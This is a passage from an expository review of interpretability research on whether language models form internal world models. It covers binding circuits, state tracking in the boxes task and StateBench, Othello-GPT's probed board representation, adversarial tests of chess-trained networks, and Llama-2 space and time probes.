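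To test whether tags travel with the objects' activations, researchers exchanged the positions of two objects' activations. The model kept the original pairs, as it should if they do. A model that matched each box with whatever was next to it would have paired the apple with Box 2. The propositional probes for people and their occupations rely on the same kind of tag.

Prakash, Rott Shaham, Haklay and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of Llama-7B that do the matching. They focused on attention heads, the units within each layer that bring in information from other tokens, and identified a circuit, a set of heads that together do most of the work. Given a text that ends "Box 2 contains the", the circuit works roughly like this:

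1. In the early layers, heads at the first mention of Box 2 read the phrase around it and register where its object comes in the list, in this case second.
2. In the middle layers, heads at "Box 2" in the question look back to the first mention and collect that position.
3. Other heads in the middle layers pass the position on to the last token, "the".
4. In the later layers, heads at the last token attend to the object in that position and make its name more probable.

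Until the last step, the heads pass along the object's place in the list, not the word "key". Prakash and colleagues found that a fine-tuned chat model, Vicuna-7B, uses roughly the same circuit. Two models fine-tuned on arithmetic also use it, but need additional components to reach their full accuracy.

Later work has complicated this account. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that position works well as a tag for objects near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There, the models also rely on two other mechanisms, one that uses the paired word as a cue and one that points directly to the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues had an automated system re-examine the Llama-7B circuit, and it found several heads that didn't consistently play the role the original study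 gave them. The steps above are therefore best read as a summary of what the groups of heads mostly do.

### Combining changes without going through each state

The circuit explains how a model can look up a fact that stays the same. A model that tracks changes could keep a record of the current state and revise it after each operation, as a person with pen and paper would. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, learn to do this when trained on a pure tracking task. They trained models to predict the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 shuffles.

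Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and someone swaps the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and third, then the first and second again. Going step by step, the order changes to BAC, BCA, ACB and finally CAB. A shortcut is to combine the swaps in pairs. The first two together move the front cup to the back, and so do the last two. Doing that twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB, without working out the order after the first or third swap.

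A transformer can combine neighbouring pairs of reshufflings in one layer, pairs of those results in the next, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 reshufflings, because 2⁷ is 128, whereas applying them one at a time would take about 100 layers.

Li and colleagues found evidence that the models use this shortcut. They changed the first reshuffling in a sequence, which changed the final order. Then, at one layer at a time, they restored the original activations for an opening stretch of the sequence. The length they had to restore to bring back the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected if the models combine reshufflings in pairs. With a step-by-step method, it would grow by the same amount at each layer.

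Some models also tracked whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. For example, an even number of swaps can only turn ABC into ABC, BCA or CAB. These models computed this early and found the rest of the answer by combining. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models that used only the combining method generally did better on long sequences, but both kinds were near perfect up to about the training length and then got much worse.

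Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models, even though the models were trained to give the order after every reshuffling. They leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

### Assembling the answer when the question comes

Tang and colleagues used probes to test whether pretrained models keep a running record in the boxes task. They worked mainly with Code Llama 13B and repeated the key tests on Llama 3.1 70B. If a model kept a complete record, a probe should be able to read every object's location from the model's activations at the end of the text. They trained one linear probe per object to predict which of the seven boxes it was in, if any. For objects that the text mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

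Probes that only had to predict whether an object was in the box the question asked about reached almost 90% accuracy. That figure overstates how well they work, because most mentioned objects are not in that box, and a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about all of those. A stricter evaluation measures how many of the objects in the box the probe finds, and how many of the objects it predicts to be in the box are actually there.

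| Where the probe reads Code Llama's activations | Objects in the box that it finds | Named objects that are really there |
|---|---|---|
| Box label in each operation | 29% | 13% |
| Box label in the question | 36% | 9% |
| Last word of the question ("the") | 63% | 57% |

Probes can read the contents of the box reasonably well only at the last word, just before the model has to answer. At that word, probes for the earlier states worked best in about the same layers as the probe for the final state, and were less accurate, even in texts where the model went on to answer correctly. If the model were applying the operations one after another across its layers, the probe for the contents after the first operation should have worked best in earlier layers than the probe for the final contents.

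Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant objects from across the text at once. When an operation puts a new object into a box, attention heads link the object to the box in much the same way as in the opening description, and the same directions in the activations encode the object's position. When the model reaches the question, it selects the objects tagged with the right box, whichever sentence they came from.

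This method can leave out objects. If a box started with a key and an operation added a bell, Code Llama often named the key or the bell but rarely both. With one such operation, the first object it named was right 91% of the time, but its full answer was right only 19% of the time.

The evidence against a running record is good but incomplete. Linear probes can miss information, and the researchers tested both models without worked examples, a setting in which they do much worse than they can. But the probes did find the answer at the last word, so they can detect this kind of information.

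Tang and colleagues suspect that these models do without the pairwise combining that Li and colleagues found because the operations name the objects. "Move the cup from Box 2 to Box 1" links the cup to Box 1 in a single sentence, so a model can use it without knowing what else has happened. The harder versions of the task support this explanation. An instruction to move "the contents of Box 2" names no object, and GPT-3.5 soon did little better than the guesser on texts with such instructions. Even T5, after training on them, made almost all its mistakes where it had to interpret them. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) used this kind of instruction, with up to 32 operations per text, to build a version deliberately harder for standard transformers.

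### Removed objects and the errors they cause

Removing an object is harder to represent than adding one, because the earlier sentence that put the key in Box 1 is still in the text and still links the key to that box. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the removed object with a tag that makes it less likely to appear in the answer. The tag applies to the object wherever it is. When an instruction removed an object from a different box, the model was still less likely to name it than the other objects in the text.

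A probe could detect that an object had been removed both at the object's name and at the box label. It was more accurate at the box label, where the model could in principle record which box the object had left. Erasing this information at the box label didn't change the model's answer, but erasing it at the object's name made the model name the removed object again. So the model had more exact information than it used. The signal at the box label also faded as operations accumulated, while the signal at the object's name stayed fairly stable.

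In the original boxes task, this crude method always works because no object appears twice. If the only key has been removed from Box 1, "the key is gone" leads to the same answer as "the key is gone from Box 1". Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of text in which the two statements are not equivalent. The table shows how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Situation | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
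|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from one box, and another puts it in a different box | 62% | 1% |

The case of the hat is the weakest evidence, because a human reader might also assume that the writer had confused the boxes and meant the hat to go. The case of the two pills doesn't have this ambiguity, and the larger model was wrong about half as often there as the smaller one. The larger model also made almost no mistakes with the peach. It must therefore have some way to account for the order of the instructions.

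Erasing the removal tag at a single layer brought the missing hat or pill back in 59% to 74% of the failed cases, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. It worked in only 24% of Code Llama's failures with the peach, where the correct answer also depends on which instruction came last.

These errors show more specifically how updating is coarse. The models track that something has happened to an object, but often not where. The resulting state can also be inconsistent, since a model may treat a pill as missing from a box that nobody has touched.

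### Networks that carry a state forward

Some newer networks have a running record built in. Gated DeltaNet, for example, keeps a table of numbers that it updates at every token, and hybrid models combine such layers with ordinary attention. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares these designs with transformers on StateBench, a set of tracking problems with up to 64,000 changes. The problems come in four kinds, illustrated here with people in rooms and a counter:

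- **Fixed values:** Alice is in the basement, and any later sentence about her repeats this.
- **Replacement:** Alice enters the studio, then the canteen. Only the latest sentence about her matters.
- **Updates that use the old value:** a counter goes up by 5. The new value depends on the one before.
- **Swaps:** Alice and Carol change places. The result depends on where both of them were.

The researchers trained small models of each design on sequences of up to 256 changes. The transformers learned fixed values and replacement for sequences of the lengths seen in training but never fully learned swaps. The recurrent and hybrid models learned all four kinds of change. On every kind except swaps, they remained almost perfect up to 64,000 changes. On swaps, the best recurrent model remained accurate up to about ten times the training length.

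Ordinary pretraining did not produce the same ability. Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights, and its hybrid counterpart both got about 90% on replacement but were at chance on swaps at every length. The hybrid's architecture can carry a state forward, but learning to predict ordinary text evidently did not teach the model to do this for swaps. Wording also mattered. Small models that were almost perfect on fixed values in one format were close to chance when the same sequence was written as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet.

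### Writing down the intermediate states

Models can also keep a record outside their activations by writing it down. In the example with three boxes, a model might write "Box 1: key, cup" after the first instruction. The note then becomes part of its input. When a later instruction removes the key, the model can update Box 1 from the note and that instruction alone, without using the earlier instructions. Each word it writes also gives it another pass through its layers, so it can perform more steps in sequence than its fixed number of layers allows in a single pass.

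The link between a removal and its box fades as more operations follow. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing down each step also helps because the model then has to keep the link intact only over a short stretch of text. They did not test this explanation.

The boxes results include a limited test of whether writing more before answering helps. When Code Llama 13B listed the contents of all seven boxes instead of completing a sentence about one, its average accuracy over the seven rows of the earlier table rose from 9.7% to 18.7%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average rose from 70.9% to 73.4%. Kim and Schuster had also found that GPT models did better when they listed every box. But these lists give only the final contents and don't break the history into steps, so the gains probably understate how much a full written record could help.

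The newest results come from models trained to reason in writing before they answer. StateBench asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to produce the final state. All four did well on fixed values and replacement, but their accuracy on swaps and on updates that use the old value fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

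That is a much longer text than the twelve operations of the boxes task. On shorter swap problems, the frontier models scored above chance, which the pretrained Olmo models did not do at any length. Written reasoning may explain some of this difference, but the frontier models also differ from Olmo in size and training. Measuring the effect of written reasoning would require running the same model with and without it.

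The kind of change matters even with a written record, because mistakes last longer in some problems than in others. If a model puts Alice in the wrong room, the error disappears as soon as she enters another one. If it gets a counter wrong, every later value is wrong too. StateBench measures this as the share of steps at which altering a value could change the final answer. The share is 8% for a typical replacement problem and 76% for updates that use the old value. A model that made each update correctly 99.9% of the time and never caught a mistake would have the correct count after 1,000 updates only 37% of the time.

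## Othello: a board state learned from lists of moves

A move in the board game Othello is written as a single square but can change the discs on many others, whereas most instructions in the boxes task name the object that moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, then checked whether its activations represented the board. (Kenneth Li led this study, and Belinda Li led the one on beakers.) Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, calls the Othello studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop world models.

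### The rules, and one capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The four central squares start full, with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another of the player's discs, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

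Suppose a game opens with E3, D3 and C4:

| Move | C4 | D3 | D4 | D5 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | black | white | empty | white | black |
| Black plays E3 | empty | empty | black | white | black | black | black |
| White plays D3 | empty | white | white | white | black | black | black |
| Black plays C4 | black | white | black | white | black | black | black |

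Black can play C4 only because D4, next to it, is white and E4, the next square along, is black. At the start, D4 was black and E4 was white. Black's E3 flipped E4 and White's D3 flipped D4, but neither square appears in the list "E3, D3". If White had answered with F3, which flips E4 back to white, C4 would have been illegal. Later in a game, captures along lines that cross most of the board may have changed a square's colour several times. To predict legal moves, a network needs to compute these colours or some substitute for them.

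### Training Othello-GPT

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 512 activations per token. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The weights started at random, so the network began with no information about which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board.

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. In games the network had not seen, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

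There are far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all. Li and colleagues also removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on games with any of the four openings was 0.02%. Some of the boards may have appeared in training, because different move orders can lead to the same position, but none of the sequences that began with C5 had.

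Checking whether the network's first choice is legal is an easy test, since a position often has several legal moves and the network needs only one. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the network trained on random games gives to illegal moves. That total stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58, when few legal moves remain.

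### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and more powerful nonlinear ones, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at the model layer where it did best. Calling every square empty would get 47% of squares wrong.

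| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe was hardly better on a trained network than on an untrained one, so the evidence that the network represents the board depended on the nonlinear probe. Mitchell was at first unconvinced, because a probe that powerful might itself compute the board from a compressed copy of the move list. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt.

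The result from the untrained network is a partial answer. That network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe got a quarter of the squares wrong when reading them. But a trained network might just store the move list in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

### Flipping one disc

Li and colleagues got a better answer by intervening on the network. They took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations at the last move in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They did this at the fourth layer and every later one, because later layers also use information that the first edit doesn't change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* notes that editing a single layer also had some effect, and suggests that the network uses its board representation while still building it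 over several layers.

After the moves E3 and D3, Black can play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. If D5 were black instead of white, C6 would be illegal and D2 would be legal. No legal game leads to that altered board, since E3 and D3 can produce only one position. If the network's predictions depend on its representation of the board, editing that representation to make D5 black should remove C6 from the predicted moves and add D2.

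Li and colleagues counted an error for each illegal move among the network's top predictions and each legal move missing from them, so a network that ignored the edit to D5 would make two errors. On 1,000 altered boards that legal play can reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

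The unreachable boards provide the study's most convincing evidence. No list of moves produces such a board, so the edit cannot have worked by swapping one remembered list for another. The network must represent the squares in a way that allows combinations absent from its training, and its predictions depend on that representation.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe does work if discs are labelled by whether they belong to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. In their tests, linear probes for colour got at most 75.0% of squares right, and nonlinear ones 98.7%. The linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" got 99.6%. If errors on different squares were independent, it would get the whole board right about 77%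 of the time.

The linear probe for colour failed because the network represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Suppose one direction in the activations has a high value whenever the disc on D4 belongs to the current player. A high value then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. A linear probe for "black" has to use the same weights on every turn, so the two cases cancel out. Coding discs by owner also suits the task, because the pattern that lets Black play C4 also lets White play it when the colours are reversed, and the network can use the same computation for both. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

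This made the intervention much simpler. To change a square, they added the probe's direction to the activations at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $p_d$ is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Flipping discs this way averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

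The same group found that the network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. When they removed that signal for one disc, the network mostly predicted moves as if the disc had not flipped. Judged against the board with that disc unflipped, its predictions had an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit. The network can't apply flips one move at a time, as a person following the game would, because it has only eight layers for up to 60 moves.

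### Many local rules

Student researchers in a training programme that Nanda set up examined how the network works out the state of the board. According to Mitchell's account of their mid-2024 report, they found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron (a single unit inside a layer) implements roughly the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who moved.

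This is a reasonable guess because A4 is on the edge of the board, where a disc can capture in only five directions, one of which runs through B4. But if the move captured along the edge or a diagonal, the rule can assign discs to the wrong player, and other rules have to outweigh it. The students concluded that the network works out the board with a "bag of heuristics" of this kind.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested how much of the network fits this description. For every neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity by asking at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, where the network mostly computes legal moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

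Singh and colleagues also switched neurons off. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and disabled the neurons tied to that pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases. In positions where a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 7.9%. The neurons therefore do much of what the trees describe, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms are also involved. They cite research by Maar, which found circuits that pass on changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit the description of local rules.

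Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network uses more than one method. If it always worked out the board before the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, this order sometimes reverses, and more often as the game goes on. Few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict moves from a rule about empty squares and their neighbours, without computing the full board. Editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods.

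### Can a collection of rules be a world model?

Mitchell's doubts about abstract world models rest partly on the students' report. She wants a world model to be abstract and easy to use, as well as causally involved in the task. She accepts that Othello-GPT's board is causally involved, and says that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the results of Nanda and colleagues and failed. But she compares the collection of rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. It gives mostly accurate predictions, but nobody could easily adapt it to, say, a board of ten by ten squares. Her guess is that people have to form more abstract models because their memory and processing speed are limited, while a large network can store an enormous number of special cases. (As far as she knew, the students' report had not gone through peer review.)

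The case for calling this a world model separates the board from the method that produces it. The network applies local rules to work out a board state, which later computations use and which researchers can read with a linear probe and edit one square at a time. This meets the broad definition of a world model. The method could hardly look much tidier, because the network has so few layers that it has to run many small operations in parallel. Even a compact rule might look like many local checks once it is spread across neurons.

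Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a way to hold both views. They distinguish a grasp of the current state of the world from a grasp of the principles that connect many facts, and argue that a model can have either alongside cruder heuristics. There is very good evidence that Othello-GPT has the first, and not much that it has the second. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and says the network has a hidden model of the rules as well as the board.

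That stronger claim would need evidence that the network applies one rule of capture across the whole board. Cao and colleagues come closest to testing for the rules directly. Their linear probes could tell legal moves from moves that were illegal because they were on an occupied square, captured nothing, or were out of turn. But the probes don't show whether the network uses this information. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained each network on games from several versions of the rules, and linear probes could still read the board for each version, only a little less accurately. The board representation is evidently flexible, but the networks had seen games under every version, so this doesn't show whether they could adapt to a new one.

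### Seven more models

Most of this work concerns one small network, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They compared versions pretrained on ordinary text with versions that were not. The table gives the range of error rates across the seven models, in per cent.

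| Training games | One move, no text training | One move, after text training | Two moves, no text training | Two moves, after text training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 130,000 championship games | 3.6–5.7 | 3.3–13.7 | 21.9–28.1 | 25.4–37.2 |
| 2 million random games | 7.7–16.3 | 7.6–16.6 | 26.4–36.3 | 33.2–46.9 |
| About 24 million random games | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 2.8–5.5 | 3.8–6.2 |

Knowledge of language did not help the models with Othello and often made them worse at it. The models also needed many examples, since even after 2 million games they chose an illegal move about one time in ten. Predicting two moves in a row was harder in every setting.

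Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' activations. They looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's, and found that the transformed activations were 69% to 97% similar to the other model's. They think this is considerably stronger evidence for a shared board model than probes can give.

That conclusion is doubtful. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. The two most similar models, BART and Mistral, still chose illegal moves 32% and 34% of the time after training on that many random games, so their similarity did not come from representing the board accurately. Models that learn from the same lists of moves may easily represent the same regularities, such as which squares tend to follow which, without representing who owns each disc. The results do show that very different models can all learn to predict legal moves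 almost perfectly from enough data.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

A low average error rate can also hide weaknesses that ordinary games rarely expose. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such weaknesses in chess. They trained 24 networks with 86 million weights each, using four training methods on each of six sets of games. Three sets contained random legal games. The other three were high-quality games from the Millionbase database, games by the chess program Stockfish, and games between people on the website Lichess. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

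The networks then played Black against an adversary that made only legal moves. After the moves so far, $s$, the strongest adversary chose the move $a^*$ that made some illegal reply as probable as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\; \max_{b\ \text{illegal}} M(b \mid s, a)$$

$M$ is the probability that the network gives to reply $b$. The adversary won if the network made an illegal move before the game ended. The table shows how often the adversary beat networks with standard next-token training, in 1,000 games that began with ten moves from the training data. In these games, each network picked at random from its four most probable tokens.

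| Training games | Random opponent (%) | Strongest adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| 2 million random | 88.6 | 99.5 |
| 10 million random | 70.3 | 95.8 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 95.4 | 99.8 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 32.6 | 78.7 |
| 16 million Lichess | 24.6 | 65.4 |

The test is strict because errors accumulate over a game. But a network with a 99.75% chance of being right on each move would get through 70 moves without a mistake in 84% of games, so the adversary was finding positions where the networks were much weaker than average.

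The Lichess network appears to be the most reliable partly because it steers games towards familiar positions. When it always played its most probable move and the game began with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening, the adversary's success rate rose by 48 points to 86.4%. Some networks trained to predict all legal moves at once also failed abruptly when games ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that these networks lack an abstract board. The cause may equally be the position embeddings, which encode how far along the list each move is and had no training beyond that point.

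They also argue that the board a probe reads has little causal role in most of these networks. When the network trained on 10 million random games always made its most probable move, an adversary that tried to make the probe's board wrong succeeded in 54.1% of games, compared with 97.2% for the strongest adversary. Only 14.4% of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the probe's board. In the other cases, the activations held enough information to rule out the move, but the network made it anyway.

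This may not conflict with the Othello interventions, because the two groups studied different layers. Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes at the last layer, where the network has finished its computation and only has to turn the result into a move. Board information there may be left over from earlier layers that did use it. The failures don't depend on any probe, and they are good evidence that a model can have near-perfect average accuracy and still have large gaps. How Othello-GPT would do against the same kind of adversary is unknown.

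### From one game to ordinary text

Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction alone can produce a detailed representation of a state that nobody described to the network, and that the network can use it. Hazineh and colleagues, as cited by Singh and colleagues, found a linear representation of the board even in networks with one layer and one attention head. A text predictor can therefore learn more than surface patterns. It is much less clear how often general language models form and use such representations of the situations in their texts.

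A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, while a story leaves most of its world unstated. Poker is a little closer to a story, because players can't see one another's cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-2 on about two million simulated hands. A nonlinear probe could identify the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear one with about 80%. The player's chance of winning was much harder to read. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the true values, which means they accounted for about a third of the variation. Both kinds of information were clearest in the early layers, before the network had processed the cards much, so the nonlinear probe may have computed some of this information itself.

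The choice of training games matters too. Random play covers the possibilities of Othello fairly evenly, but people who play to win repeat the same patterns, as people do when they write. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games represented the board less accurately and made more illegal moves than the version trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues found that it may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same position. It also had far fewer games to learn from, so its weaknesses can't all be attributed to the style of play.

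Perhaps the most important difference is how often the next token depends on the state. In Othello, every token depends on the colours of many discs, so it always helps the network to keep the whole board available. The next word of a story rarely depends on where every object is. In the boxes task, Code Llama apparently collected the contents of a box only when a question required them. Even Othello-GPT sometimes finds the legal moves before it has completed the board late in a game, when simpler cues are often enough. As an intermediate test, Li and colleagues suggested looking for the same kind of board in language models whose training text happened to include records of games.

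## A map and a timeline decoded from Llama-2

Othello-GPT can compute the board from the moves in its input. But the words "Los Angeles" don't indicate where the city is, so a language model given only those words must get any information about its location from training. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world and a timeline of about 3,000 years from Llama-2's activations. Their results are some of the best-known evidence for world models in general-purpose language models. However, even fixed word vectors contain a less precise version of the same map, so the high scores don't establish how much geography the model itself represents.

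### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six lists of names and titles, three for places and three for points in time. They kept a place on the world list only if its Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years, since a model is unlikely to have learned the location of a place whose name almost never appeared in its training data.

They trained a separate linear probe on each layer's activations at the last token of each name. The table gives the probe's R² on names held out of its training, at a layer 60% of the way through each version of Llama-2.

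| List | Names | The probe predicts | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
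| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every list. Pythia, a family of smaller models, did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to Pythia's training on 300 billion tokens of text instead of 2 trillion. Nonlinear probes raised R² by at most 0.02 and sometimes lowered it, so unlike the first Othello results, these results don't depend on a powerful probe.

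The model seems to retrieve a place's location whenever it reads the name. Putting the question "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name barely changed the probe's accuracy. Putting ten random tokens there lowered it, which surprised the researchers. For headlines, the probe was more accurate on a full stop added at the end than on the last word, perhaps because the model stores a summary of the sentence at full stops.

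New York City is the clear exception. Many of its entries are schools, churches and housing projects that few people outside the neighbourhood ever write about, so Gurnee and Tegmark expected a low score. The largest model also had its biggest relative advantage on this list, and they suggest that larger models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. (A map of scattered points still says nothing about which streets connect them, which a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan has to learn.)

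### How country labels can pass for a map

An invented example shows how well a probe can score with nothing but country labels. Three countries have three cities each. One probe places every city at the centre of its country. Another puts all nine cities in the right south-to-north order but places the countries too close together.

| Country | True latitudes | Country centres only | Right order, countries too close together |
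|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | 6, 10, 14 | 10, 10, 10 | 16, 20, 24 |
| Middle | 26, 30, 34 | 30, 30, 30 | 26, 30, 34 |
| Northern | 46, 50, 54 | 50, 50, 50 | 36, 40, 44 |

The true latitudes have a mean of 30, and their squared distances from it add up to 2,496. The first probe is wrong by 4 degrees for six cities, so its squared errors add up to 96 and its R² is 1 − 96/2,496, or 0.96. The second is wrong by 10 degrees for six cities, so its squared errors add up to 600 and its R² is 0.76. The first probe scores much better, although its predictions don't show which of two cities in the same country is farther north.

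Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their own probes worked like the first one by removing one country at a time from the probe's training data and then applying the probe to that country. A probe that relied on a separate signal for each country would be unable to locate places in a country it wasn't trained on. They measured the results by proximity error. For Paris, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to Paris's real position than Paris's predicted position is. Random guessing gives an error of 50%.

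For the 70-billion-weight model, the average error was 7.1% when the probe's training data included other places in the same country and 16.4% when it did not. Removing whole American states from the training data raised the error from 12.1% to 18.8%, and removing whole boroughs of New York raised it from 26.2% to 43.3%, not far from chance. Removing whole centuries made very little difference for historical figures (11.5% and 11.9%).

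The predictions for an unseen country were generally in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledge that the model might instead have many overlapping labels that don't follow national borders. A probe trained without Portugal, for example, could still use a label for southern Europe that Portugal shares with Spain and Italy.

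Another test left one type of place, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data, and the average error rose only from 11.3% to 14.7%. So the model encodes the locations of cities and lakes in much the same way, rather than in unrelated codes that the probe combines. But this result doesn't show whether the model has a map or a set of region labels, because a lake can have a region label too.

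The wording of the world list also makes labels a more plausible explanation. About a quarter of the entries originally had a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The researchers changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the state's name. But "Iowa" was still in the text, and attention can carry that information to the last token. For those places, the model only had to encode where the state or province is.

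### The same map from word vectors

Researchers had known for years that patterns in text contain geographical information. Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities in 2009 with latent semantic analysis, a method based on which words occur in the same passages. In 2012, Louwerse and Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, so the method can work for fictional places too.

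Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, measured how much geographic information language models of the time contained. They took 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people and put each name into simple sentences such as "He lives in X". They trained probes to predict the cities' coordinates from activations in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and from static Word2Vec vectors. As a control, they trained the same probes on shuffled coordinates and measured how much smaller the error was with the real ones.

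With linear probes, the reduction was 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for the large version of BERT and 36% for GPT-2. Nonlinear probes raised these figures to 67%, 59% and 42%, putting Word2Vec ahead of BERT. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, so the predictions usually placed a city on the right continent but were not much more precise than that. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models encoded only limited geographical information. They also found that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones.

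Gurnee and Tegmark thought the models were too small, since the largest had 345 million weights. Their results partly support this, but they didn't test static vectors on their lists, so it isn't clear how much of Llama-2's 0.91 requires a language model.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the comparison for two of the six lists, places in the world and historical figures. He used the same names, the same training and test split, and the same kind of probe, but replaced the activations with static word embeddings. For "Caspian Sea", he averaged the embeddings of the two words, each a list of 300 numbers.

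| Source of the numbers | Places, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.88 | 0.79 |

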